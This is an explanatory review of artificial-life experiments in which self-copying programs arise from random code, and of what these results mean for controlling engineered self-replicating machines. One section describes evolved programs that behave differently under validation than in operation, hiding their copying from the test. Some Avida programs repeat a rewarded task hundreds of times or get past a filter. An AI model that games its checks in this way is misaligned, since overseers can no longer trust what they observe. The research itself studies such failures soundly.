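Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories built an early soup of this kind, called Amoeba, in the 1990s. *Modelling of abiogenesis* (Tyler, 1996) quotes a *New Scientist* report on it. The soup had 1,000 memory slots, 700 of which initially held random strings of 1 to 25 instructions, drawn from a set of 16. As the strings ran, they occasionally moved or copied pieces of code between slots, and about 3 per cent of these events produced a string that could copy itself.

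A later version had 32 instructions, chosen so that a random sequence would need nine essential ones to replicate. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports that colonies of about 200 replicators formed, and that some members had only seven of these instructions. Neighbours in a colony shared their instruction pointers, much like the social programs in Tierra, so a member did not need the code for holding on to its own pointer. If each essential instruction has to be one particular choice out of 32, a sequence that needs seven is 32², or about 1,000, times as likely to arise by chance as one that needs nine.

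Amoeba has no write protection, so any program can overwrite any other. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, made the conditions harder by adding Tierra-style pattern-based addressing and a source of extra disorder. Replicators still arose spontaneously, although researchers had thought such changes would make this highly unlikely. First some instructions became more common than others, then short pieces of code spread through the memory, and finally some of these pieces combined into replicators.

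### Joining random programs in pairs

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues introduced a simpler soup in 2024, with no reaper, no memory to reserve and no instruction for releasing offspring. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) describes each program as a "tape" of 64 random bytes in a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only a small fraction of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing. A program reads and writes through two heads on the same tape as its code, so it can change itself while it runs.

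The system repeatedly picks two tapes at random, joins them into one of 128 bytes and runs the result as a single program, up to a maximum number of steps. It then cuts the tape in the middle and puts both halves back. It never scores a program. The language has an instruction for copying a single byte, but a program that is to copy itself must repeat that instruction with the heads in the right places:

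```
before   [ replicator      ][ another program ]
run      byte 0 to place 64, byte 1 to place 65, and so on
after    [ replicator      ][ replicator      ]
```

The copy replaces the other program, so the total number of programs stays the same, but a replicator can still spread quickly. Suppose every program takes part in one interaction per round, and a replicator copies itself whenever it comes first in the pair, which happens half the time. While replicators are rare, their number grows by about 50 per cent per round, so a single one could have 100,000 descendants after about 29 rounds if nothing damaged them.

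The 2024 experiments detected replicators by compressing the whole soup of programs. Copies compress much better than random bytes, so the compressed size drops sharply when a replicator takes over. Replicators tended to arise from random programs in several simple languages, and the team argued that interactions between programs were an effective way of finding them. Compression can't show when the first replicator appeared, or whether any died out before one took over.

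### What the interactions contribute

By 2026 the team had a direct test for replicators. It joins a program to random bytes and runs the pair, then joins whatever is in the second half to new random bytes and runs that, continuing for five runs. It does this in nine separate chains and counts how many of the original 64 bytes recur in the same positions in at least three chains. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a replicator. The threshold is below 64 because some replicators leave a few unimportant bytes of the other program in place.

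Knierim and colleagues used this test to separate the appearance of a replicator from its spread. Replicators appeared when programs interacted without mutation. They also appeared when programs mutated without interacting, but those replicators could not take over the soup.

The team next compared the average number of programs it had to test before finding the first replicator. For the interacting soup, it averaged over 100 runs and counted two programs per interaction.

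| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Interactions between pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that a soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Replicators arose about six times as fast when programs interacted as they did under uniform random sampling. But when instructions were more common, random sampling without any interaction was even faster than interaction. The value 64 helps because it can start the two heads one program's length apart, the spacing needed for copying.

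Sampling a new program replaces all 64 bytes at once, whereas an interaction in this soup typically changed only 1 or 2 per cent of them before a takeover. For a closer comparison, the team gave each byte a 1 in 100 chance of mutating at each step. When all byte values were equally likely, finding a replicator this way took 440 million programs, 88 times as many as with interactions. With the most favourable mixture of byte values, it took 990,000, a fifth as many as with interactions.

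The revised conclusion therefore depends on whether the experimenters or the interactions set the mixture of bytes. Interactions turned uniformly random bytes into a richer mixture without help, as happened in the first stage of Amoeba, and outperformed every form of random search that started from uniform bytes. To do better than the interactions, Knierim and colleagues had to know which byte values were instructions. But making half the bytes instructions specifies very little about how to build a replicator, so their results are still good evidence that interactions are not an unusually powerful way to find one.

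They also tested whether replicators have to be assembled from smaller pieces, as Amoeba's third stage might suggest. They tracked every stretch of bytes that programs copied and cancelled any interaction that combined earlier stretches to more than a set depth. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly when the limit was as low as two, but they no longer took over. When all copying was banned, so that programs could change a byte only by adding or subtracting one, replicators still appeared in about 40 per cent of runs within 50 million epochs. Replicators in Amoeba may well have usually arisen from building blocks, but the simpler soup could produce them without any.

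### Replicators that left no room for anything else

The 2024 team had also produced replicators from random machine code for the Z80 microprocessor. Cicala and colleagues used the Z80 to test whether programs that had to develop copying on their own could also develop another ability.

The population of 524,288 (2^19) programs is divided into 32 niches, each a 128 × 128 grid. Each niche has its own polynomial, such as 2n or n² + n. In each epoch, each program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one of its 32 bytes replaced at random. The system then selects pairs of programs. A program's partner is a neighbour in 95 per cent of cases, and otherwise it can be any program in any niche.

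Before a pair can interact, the system tests the first program in a step called validation. It puts a number from 0 to 15 into the processor's register D and runs the program for up to 512 instructions. Register E must then contain the value of the polynomial, or its remainder after division by 256. If the result is correct for three different inputs, the pair interacts with a probability of up to 1. Otherwise, the probability is 0.3. An interaction joins the two programs, runs the combined 64 bytes from the beginning and splits them again.

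The first replicators to spread were of a type that the team calls Load–Push. The Z80 has an instruction that loads the next two bytes into a register and another that pushes the register's contents into memory, starting from the far end of the tape. In hexadecimal notation, their codes are 01 and C5. A tape that simply repeats these two bytes runs as follows:

```
01         load the next two bytes
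C5 01      (the two bytes)
C5         push them into memory
01         load the next two bytes
...
```

The two bytes the program loads are the codes for "push" and "load", so it writes more of the same pattern into its partner. Because it has no loop and each load and push transfers only two bytes, it needs a long chain of these instructions to make a full copy, and the chain occupies the whole tape.

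The number of niches whose task was solved fell as Load–Push replicators spread. A task counted as solved when at least a tenth of the programs in its niche gave correct answers for all 16 inputs. Solving a task more than tripled a program's chance of interacting, but this did not help a program that could not copy itself, because replicators wrote over it.

The second type of replicator uses LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of bytes. It takes the source address, the destination and the number of bytes from three register pairs and repeats until it has copied them all. Since the system sets the source address to zero before each interaction, a program needs only four bytes to copy itself: two to set the destination to 32, where the partner begins, and two for LDIR. The other 28 bytes are free. LDIR replicators reliably displaced the Load–Push type, and the number of solved tasks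 recovered and then grew.

The phrase "self-replication from random code" needs qualification because, although the system itself never copies a program, the processor's designers had provided an instruction that does nearly all the copying. A given four-byte sequence has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of occurring at the start of a random tape, so even half a million tapes were unlikely to include this exact replicator at the outset. Load–Push may have appeared first because even an incomplete chain writes part of itself, so it can develop more gradually.

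LDIR replicators also tolerate mutation better than Load–Push replicators. Only one random change in eight hits one of their four working bytes, whereas every byte of a Load–Push replicator is part of the copying code. The team mutated and copied each type of replicator up to eight times in succession, with 100 trials for each number of mutations. LDIR programs remained functional significantly more often.

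This robustness was enough to bring about the takeover without any tasks, but tasks made it considerably faster in a comparison of 100 runs with tasks and 100 without. The takeover took longer without tasks even though every selected pair interacted in those runs, which gave replicators more opportunities to copy themselves. An LDIR replicator had room for a solution, and once it had one, it interacted about three times as often as a replicator that failed the test.

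### What happened when the best instruction was missing

Cicala and colleagues tested whether the result depended on LDIR by making it and two closely related instructions do nothing. They kept a third related instruction, LDD, which copies a single byte and moves backwards. A program that uses LDD has to set the addresses and the count and include its own loop. The version the team tested took 11 bytes.

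LDD replicators consistently took over when programs were rewarded for solving tasks, though far more slowly than LDIR replicators had. Without that reward, the takeover was still incomplete after 10 million epochs, ten times the usual length of a run.

Cicala and colleagues conclude that when one way of reproducing is blocked, another evolves. Their experiment supports this only for a case in which a workable alternative remained, because they removed the easiest route to compact copying but left a harder one available. It doesn't show how populations would fare with all block-copying instructions disabled.

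### Programs that treated the test differently

Validation includes a charge for running time. If a program passes and uses k instructions on average, its chance of interacting is

1 − C × k/512.

C was 0.3 in most experiments, but Cicala and colleagues also tried eight values from 0 to 0.7, with 100 runs of each. Programs executed fewer instructions during validation when C was higher, while the overall rate at which solutions emerged did not change. Most of the reduction came from a "halt" instruction that ended the program as soon as the answer was ready. A program that passed but never halted would use all 512 instructions, so with C at 0.7 its chance of interacting would be 0.3, no better than if it had failed.

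In a minority of runs, programs evolved that halted during validation but not during interactions. An unintended difference between the two made this possible. Register D holds the test input during validation, so it is non-zero 15 times out of 16, but the system always sets it to zero for an interaction. A program that halts only when D is non-zero therefore stops early in nearly every test but keeps running during an interaction, when it can copy itself into its partner.

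Some lineages used the same difference to skip copying. During validation the second half of the tape is blank and the system discards it afterwards, so copying there wastes 32 to 46 instructions. One program that calculates n² avoids this by reading the same bytes in two ways:

```
from byte 3:   ED 4B ED B0   load a number from memory
from byte 4:      4B ED B0   set the count to 32, then LDIR
```

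The program normally starts at byte 3 and reads ED B0, the code for LDIR, as part of an address. It then adds register D to a running total. If D is zero, a jump sends the pointer back to byte 4, and the program uses LDIR to copy itself. Otherwise, it calculates the square.

Skipping the copy gives a program only a small advantage, because an ordinary halt after copying and calculating already provides most of the benefit. Saving 46 instructions raises the chance of interacting by about 2.7 percentage points when C is 0.3 and by about 6.3 when C is 0.7. This may be why conditional halting remained uncommon, even though it became significantly more frequent as the charge rose.

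Ofria's Avida organisms had also behaved differently under test because their inputs differed, but that difference got them past a filter against fast copying. The Z80 programs still had to calculate the right answers and avoided only unnecessary work. Even so, an observer who ran the n² program only under validation conditions would usually see no copying and could easily conclude that it was not a replicator.

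### Harder tasks and built-in copying

The 32 tasks comprised 18 linear, 10 quadratic and 4 cubic polynomials. Programs rarely reached the harder ones directly. Programs in completely isolated niches solved only linear tasks. An exchange rate of 5 per cent between niches worked significantly better than a rate of zero or 50 per cent.

The team also gave the whole population one task at a time, so each task had 32 times as many programs. These populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, and partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help. As with EQU in Avida, solutions to easier tasks were useful starting points for harder ones, but here programs had to carry them between niches.

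Cicala and colleagues traced which solved niches had most often supplied the programs that solved a new task. They then trained populations on a sequence of tasks based on this ancestry, beginning with 2n, n² + n and 2n² + n. These populations did much better on quadratic and cubic tasks than populations trained on the simpler-looking sequence n, n², n³.

For another comparison, the system itself replaced the second program in each interacting pair with an exact copy of the first. Each version ran 2,000 times.

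| Tasks | Runs that solved a task, evolved copying | Runs that solved a task, built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | large majority | large majority |
| Quadratic | about 50–60% | over 96% on average |
| Cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Built-in copying was clearly better for solving harder tasks. It left all 32 bytes for calculation and never made errors that could destroy a solution. Programs that had to copy themselves reached the same tasks from a wider variety of ancestral niches, and extra mutation in the system with built-in copying did not reproduce this variety. But the variety did not lead to more solutions, so there is no reason to let copying evolve if the only goal is to calculate polynomials.

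The overhead in the evolved programs includes instructions as well as space. The following figures are for one example of each kind, averaged over the 16 possible inputs.

| Task | Instructions in validation, evolved copying | Instructions in validation, built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| n + 1 | 15 | 3 |
| 2n | 55 | 5 |
| n² | 26 | 23 |
| n² + n | 25 | 22 |
| n³ | 92 | 48 |
| n³ + n² + n | 88 | 44 |

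The gap is smallest for the two quadratic tasks, where the self-copying programs skip the copy during validation. The program for n + 1 instead saves work by copying only the nine bytes it needs, leaving the rest of its partner's tape unchanged.

When the team increased the number of niches to 64 and added harder polynomials, a 32-byte self-copying program evolved that calculates n⁶ + n² + n. It computes this as n(1 + n(1 + n⁴)), so it can repeatedly multiply one running total by n without storing the separate powers. It also uses its own code as a list of addresses to jump to. The researchers turned it into a program for a polynomial of degree 14 by changing a single byte.

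### Programs that could steal energy

Copying in all these soups destroys another program. In *Tapes Together Strong*, programs could also take energy from their partners. Its soup contained 16,384 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes. Each program received 24 units of energy per epoch, could store up to 255, and used one unit for every instruction it executed. The main experiments used ten random seeds and ran for 6 million epochs.

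Paired programs shared a 64-byte tape, but each had its own processor, and both ran at once. At every step, a program's chance of executing its next instruction equalled its share of the pair's energy, so a program with 150 units would execute instructions three times as often as a partner with 50. An added instruction, STEAL, took energy from the partner, but only 80 per cent of it reached the program that executed STEAL.

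The researchers could write a replicator of 11 bytes by hand. If copying costs 11 units and a theft takes 16, one encounter changes a program's energy as follows:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains by stealing whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up worse off than two that don't. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In standard models with random pairing and no memory of earlier encounters, defectors outcompete cooperators, but stealing remained limited in the soup under the same conditions. The researchers call the programs that did not steal cooperative, but point out that they still reproduced by overwriting their partners. In one recorded encounter, such a program overwrote its partner's STEAL instruction, then began copying itself over the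 rest of the partner's code.

Part of the explanation is that a thief can run out of energy before it has finished copying itself. Let ε be the energy each program receives, L the number of writes needed for a copy, δ the amount taken with each write and α the fraction that reaches the thief. Each write then costs the pair 1 + (1 − α)δ units, and copying fails if

2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ).

With ε = 24, L = 11 and α = 0.8, the pair runs out of energy when δ exceeds about 16.8. This agrees well with an experiment without mutation, in which thieves became much less common when the amount per theft rose from 16 to 32. However, the formula assumes that programs have no savings and steal with every write, and neither has to be true in the soup.

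Other results fit less well. The researchers made STEAL easier to evolve and varied both its efficiency and the amount taken. If waste limited stealing, theft should have been more common when it was more efficient, but about 21 per cent of programs stole at an efficiency of 0.25 and 20 per cent at 0.95. The share varied more with the amount taken, from 7.5 per cent at 24 units to 31 per cent at 16, but without a steady trend. At 64 units it was 30 per cent, although the formula predicts starvation at three of the four efficiencies tested.

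The researchers suggest that the timing of reproduction also matters, and illustrate this with a simpler model of 1,000 agents that either cooperate or defect. The agent with more energy is more likely to replace the other. If replacement depends on their energy after the encounter, defectors can use what they have just gained, and they take over. If it depends on their energy beforehand, cooperators win because they have saved more from earlier encounters. When agents also inherited the timing rule and it could evolve, cooperators took over as long as mutual defection did not increase the pair's total energy. This is a possible mechanism for the soup, but the model does not show that the machine-code programs worked that way.

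The results depend heavily on the rules. In another set of runs, the program with more energy always ran first, and programs with more than 128 units received no free energy. When each theft took a fixed 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population.

How programs were paired mattered when some places had more energy than others. Populations paired at random stayed simple and had little energy. When programs interacted only with their neighbours, efficient copying code developed in the richer areas and later spread to the poorer ones.

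The researchers also let programs earn energy by doing arithmetic. A program could add a fixed number to its own input, or add its partner's input to its own. If both calculated the joint sum, each earned 6ε, compared with 5ε if both worked alone. A program that worked alone while its partner calculated the joint sum earned 7ε and left the partner with 2ε. Despite this incentive to work alone, programs mostly evolved to calculate the joint sum, and did so more often when they interacted only with neighbours. Programs solved fewer tasks when free energy was plentiful. When they no longer had easy access to their partner's input and had to evolve their own way of passing the numbers to each other, joint solutions became much rarer and solitary ones more common.

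## What the experiments can say about engineered replicators

An engineer who builds a self-copying machine wants it to do some other job too, whereas nobody built the programs in these soups to do one. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea since the seventeenth century, Taylor and Dorin (2020) use the term "maker-replicators" for machines that would manufacture goods as well as copies of themselves, and "evo-replicators" for replicators that can evolve, like most of the programs described so far. People who work on maker-replicators usually regard evolution as a danger, because it could make the machines behave in ways their designers did not expect.

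Nitschke and Eiben concluded that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. Predictions about such machines are therefore based on biology and software.

### The argument from selection

The argument requires only Lewontin's conditions, which amount to heritable differences in how many copies the machines leave, so it can apply to a factory that does not resemble a Tierran program. If such machines keep reproducing, the variants that leave more copies become more common, whatever the designer wanted. Selection preserves a function only if it helps the machine reproduce, or if losing it would damage something else that does, however much the designer values it.

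Suppose a machine spends a tenth of its working time making solar panels for its owners and the rest copying itself. A variant that has lost the ability to make panels finishes each copy in 90 per cent of the time the original takes, so its descendants gradually outnumber the panel-makers.

How gradually a faster-reproducing variant takes over depends on the number of generations. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* discusses a machine that would build copies of itself on the Moon from local materials. Each machine would make two copies per generation, giving roughly two million machines after 13 generations. If materials were plentiful, the variant without panels would outnumber the others by the end only if it arose in the first generation. A variant that reproduced 2.36 times as fast, as an Avida program did after losing its translation step, could arise as late as the seventh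 generation and still outnumber the others. By then, the machines would have made about 2,200 copies. Many Tierra and Avida runs lasted a thousand generations or more, so small advantages had far longer to build up.

### Languages that tolerate mutation

Ray designed Tierra's language so that altered programs would often still work. He made its instruction set about as small as the genetic code, with 32 instructions to DNA's 64 three-letter codons, which specify 20 amino acids. Some versions of the Core War language have only ten operations, but most of these include numbers, and Ray counted about 10^11 different instructions once the numbers are included. A processor with 32-bit instructions has 2^32 possible instructions, or about 4.3 billion.

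Tierran instructions therefore contain no numbers. A program that needs one builds it in a register by flipping and shifting bits. Jumps don't use numerical addresses either, which would make insertions especially damaging. If a jump led to address 60 and an error inserted an instruction at address 20, the intended target would move to 61 and the jump would miss it. A Tierran jump searches for a matching template, so it still finds its target after the insertion.

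Ray called ordinary machine languages "brittle" because almost none of the possible programs in them work. He wrote that computer viruses and worms can copy themselves but cannot evolve, and he thought it unlikely that they ever would. He recognised that this might remove one of his reasons for using a virtual computer, the fear of evolving viruses. *Taking the redpill* (2011) summarises a 2008 paper in which Iliopoulos, Adami and Ször similarly concluded that x86, the machine language of most personal computers, allows too few neutral mutations for new functions to evolve, so an evolving virus would need a language in which more mutations are neutral. A lineage can accumulate neutral mutations on the way to a useful function, as an Avida lineage did before it evolved EQU.

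If a factory's control software is as brittle as ordinary software, most random changes will stop the factory from reproducing. But ordinary machine code can sometimes evolve. Cicala and colleagues obtained replicators, and then better ones, in the machine code of a commercial microprocessor. Their programs were only 32 bytes long, though, and a large control program would have many more ways to fail.

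Brittleness also protects less against losing a function than against evolving a new one. Mutations can easily break the code for making solar panels, and if that code is separate from the code for reproduction, the machine will go on reproducing without it. Even where most mutations are fatal, some of the rest can be very advantageous, as Hasegawa found when he tested single mutations in his von Neumann reproducer.

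*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports a similar combination. In one design, errors in a language model's output mutated the replicator's genome. Most mutations fell in code and were lethal, but selection still improved copying. Parts of the genome that selection did not affect changed at random, including the part that controlled mutation.

A physical replicator might also be less brittle than ordinary software. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) proposes a set of simple machines that would together copy themselves from a coded description. Their operation depends mainly on the position and orientation of a few active components, so changing a single bit should have little effect. Adding or deleting a bit would have profound effects. Both predictions are based on the design, not on measurements.

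### Replicators that nobody wrote

People who wanted to study evolution wrote the ancestors in Tierra and Avida, so those programs might have been unusually good at evolving. Thomas LaBar and two colleagues checked this in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* with 170 randomly generated Avida replicators. They generated a billion programs at each of three lengths and kept those that could divide within a set time and whose offspring could also reproduce. This left 6 programs of 8 instructions, 58 of 15 and 106 of 30. Many others divided, but into two programs that could not reproduce.

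Each replicator founded ten populations, which evolved for 1,000 generations with selection for copying speed alone. Most replicators more than doubled their rate of reproduction. About 3 per cent did not, and the researchers called these "evolutionary sterile". The term overstates the result, since a replicator whose rate rose by 90 per cent would have counted as sterile.

The researchers also rewarded the 58 15-instruction programs for performing Avida's nine logic functions. After 10,000 generations, all 58 had evolved at least one function in at least one population. The hand-written ancestor of the same length did worst, evolving functions in only one of its ten populations. Skilful design of the ancestor therefore doesn't explain why Avida programs evolve, though Avida's forgiving language still might, because the random replicators used it too.

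LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, compared how different replicators evolve. They re-examined the billion programs of 15 instructions under a rule that kept the length fixed, and found 75 replicators. All but one fell into two groups, "hc" (62 programs) and "fg" (12 programs), named after instruction pairs that their members shared.

Before it can copy itself, a program has to set the place it reads from and the place it writes to 15 instructions apart. The hc programs do this with a jump. The fg programs run their copy loop 14 or 15 times just to move both places forward, then return the reading place to the beginning and run the loop again to make the copy. If the loop has L instructions, V of which copy a symbol, the most efficient programs of each kind need

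hc: 15 − L + 15L/V steps

fg: 15L + 15 − L + 15L/V steps.

With a loop of five instructions, one of which copies, the totals are 85 and 160. An hc program's loop is at the end of its genome and can easily expand to include a second copying instruction, which reduces its total to 54. In an fg program, the same expansion takes at least two mutations.

The best hc programs evolved faster copying than any others, but hc programs as a group were worse at acquiring logic functions. Only 26 of the 62 evolved a function in any of their ten populations, compared with 10 of the 12 fg programs. The researchers then repeated the test with descendants that had first evolved for 1,000 generations under selection for speed alone. This time only 7 of the hc programs evolved a function, while 10 of the fg programs still did. LaBar and colleagues explain that improvements to copying had taken over instructions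 that could otherwise have mutated into new functions. With only 15 instructions, programs had little room for both, so the trade-off may be weaker in longer genomes.

This is only partly reassuring for someone who wants an engineered replicator to stay as it is. The programs that improved most at copying were among those that had the most trouble evolving new functions, and a replicator that copies faster because a useful function has been lost or weakened no longer matches its design.

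Ellery and Eiben apply the Avida work to physical machines. They point out that a replicator cannot evolve if every mutation stops it from reproducing, and suggest that engineers might design machines in which every mutation causes a malfunction. LaBar and his colleagues had discussed such a replicator only as a possibility. The programs they called "sterile" had merely failed to double their rate of reproduction, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone could build a machine with this property.

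### From one error in a thousand to one in a trillion

The experimenters deliberately introduced the copying errors that evolution needed. Tierra's usual settings produced an average of one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so a copy of an 80-instruction program contained 0.032 to 0.08 errors on average. If 375 such programs each copied themselves once, about 12 to 30 of the copies would be altered.

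An engineer would try to make errors as rare as possible. Imagine a machine with one undetected heritable error per 10^12 copies. Over 10^9 copies, the expected number of altered machines is

10^9 × 10^−12 = 0.001,

which means a 1 in 1,000 chance that even one copy is altered. At Tierra's rates, the same number of copies would include 32 to 80 million altered ones. The hypothetical machines would almost certainly not vary, so selection would have nothing to act on. Nor does such accuracy have to be very expensive. According to Ellery and Eiben, the resources needed for checking copies grow only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially.

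This is the strongest reason to doubt that engineered replicators would evolve like Tierran programs, but it depends on the number of copies. A population that triples every generation reaches 10^9 in 19 generations. After 25 generations it has made about 8.5 × 10^11 copies, and the chance that at least one is altered has risen to 57 per cent.

The effect of an error rate also depends on whether it is measured per copy or per symbol. Ellery and Eiben describe a rate of one error per 10^9 bits as routine in space systems and one per 10^15 as desirable. If a machine's description were a billion bits long, the routine rate would produce an average of one error per copy. The desirable rate would alter one copy in a million, or about two machines in their planned population.

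Changes can also arise without random copying errors. Once parasites had evolved in Tierra, they rearranged other programs' code even when Ray had switched mutation off. Fifty-three of LaBar and colleagues' 75 fixed-length replicators made altered copies without random errors, because their own instructions put parts of the copy in the wrong place. An engineer who measured only how accurately a machine transmitted its description could miss such changes.

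But selection may reduce the error rate, because most errors are harmful. *Self-Replicating Language Models* reports experiments in which the genome was a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Mutations broke these replicators, and their populations either collapsed or switched mutation off, which ended their evolution.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that engineers can prevent evolutionary divergence by combining error correction with a limit on the number of generations. In one scenario it discusses, space probes multiply to about 10^47 within 150 generations. One error per 10^12 copies would then produce about 10^35 altered probes, so a limit on generations would be an important safeguard. But the machines would have to inherit the limit too. A variant with a broken generation counter would have a very large reproductive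 advantage, because it would go on reproducing after all the others had stopped. The counter would therefore have to be copied especially reliably, and Ellery and Eiben suggest protecting it by storing multiple copies of the relevant instructions.

### Building a machine instead of copying a string

Avida programs copy a symbol with a single instruction. A self-copying factory would have to find and refine materials, power itself, make every part and assemble the parts correctly. Taylor and Dorin point out that von Neumann's cellular model left all this out. It had no energy or conservation of matter, so his machine could create parts from nothing. Scientific American describes the omission as an advantage because it lets researchers concentrate on the flow of information, but it also removes much of the problem an engineer would face. *Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph to thrive on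 the moon* (2018) says that a self-replicating machine, unlike artificial life, has to deal with a real environment.

Difficult construction would not prevent selection, but it could change which traits selection favours. Tierran programs spend nearly all their time copying instructions, so they gain a lot by shortening their genomes. If a factory spent 1 per cent of its time copying its description and the rest on construction, halving the description would save only half a per cent of its time. Leaving out a heavy component not needed for reproduction could save much more. Such factories might therefore soon stop making a useful product, while keeping useless instructions for a long time.

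A self-replicating factory probably could not use some of the shortcuts that evolved in software. The von Neumann reproducers in Avida could skip translation because the same copier worked on every part of them, but a device that duplicates a factory's instruction tape cannot also duplicate its motors.

LaBar and colleagues raise a related reservation about their own experiments. Avida gives every program a basic supply of energy without requiring it to do anything. If programs had to perform a task to get any energy, the code for that task might become integrated with the copying code, which could limit how far copying improved. It might also make other functions easier to evolve. A factory that collects its own power could not keep reproducing if it lost that ability.

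Designers could also control replicators by limiting the materials they need. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machine would depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth and on metals such as tungsten and nickel from a central supply on the Moon. Cutting off either supply would stop replication. No mutation could create sodium, though one might reduce the amount that each copy needed. Withholding salt would not work on Mars, however, and the central supply points would become bottlenecks as the population grew.

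Operators could use the salt as a reward by supplying it only in exchange for solar panels. A machine that stopped making panels would stop reproducing. But selection would favour whatever the operators accepted as a panel, so they would have to test for what they wanted. Avida programs that received processor time for every repetition of EQU evolved to perform it hundreds of times per copy.

### Whether engineers can prevent evolution

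Specialists disagree about whether a useful self-replicating machine could be incapable of evolving. Taylor and Dorin describe a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating factories for use in space. According to its report, a machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably also need some ability to reprogram itself. Robert Freitas, who took part in the study, later argued with Ralph Merkle that people could make evolution impossible by keeping control of the machines' instructions or raw materials. They wanted the law to prohibit physical replicators that were not inherently safe. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, an American think tank, recommended against designs that could withstand mutation or evolve, which in effect means building in the brittleness that Ray had tried to remove.

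Taylor and Dorin see a conflict between control and usefulness. They argue that a designer cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet, and that machines cope better with unfamiliar surroundings if they can learn or evolve. But they expect designs that emphasise control and reliability to become practical sooner. Of the replicators they discuss, they think large physical machines that can evolve are the least likely to appear soon, and they regard malicious or runaway software as the more pressing danger. They observe that evolution in artificial systems tends to stop producing innovations after an initial burst. The software experiments are therefore stronger evidence that replicators can lose functions or speed up their copying than that they would keep becoming more capable.

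Ellery and Eiben think some divergence is inevitable in a growing population of self-replicating machines, and they recommend several layers of safeguards. They acknowledge that error correction may only slow evolution. They also doubt that engineers could let machines evolve while steering the process, because partial control gives a false impression of safety. Ofria's first Avida test, a small example of this, seemed to work until copying speeds began to rise. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* treats exponential growth, which requires no mutation, as the main danger.

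Taylor and Dorin suggest using software replicators to test measures meant to stop physical replicators from evolving. At one error per 10^12 copies, experimenters could not wait for mutations. They could instead test every possible single change to the design, as Hasegawa did in Avida. If the replicator was designed to perform a task, they would also need to check whether the fastest-reproducing variants still performed it.
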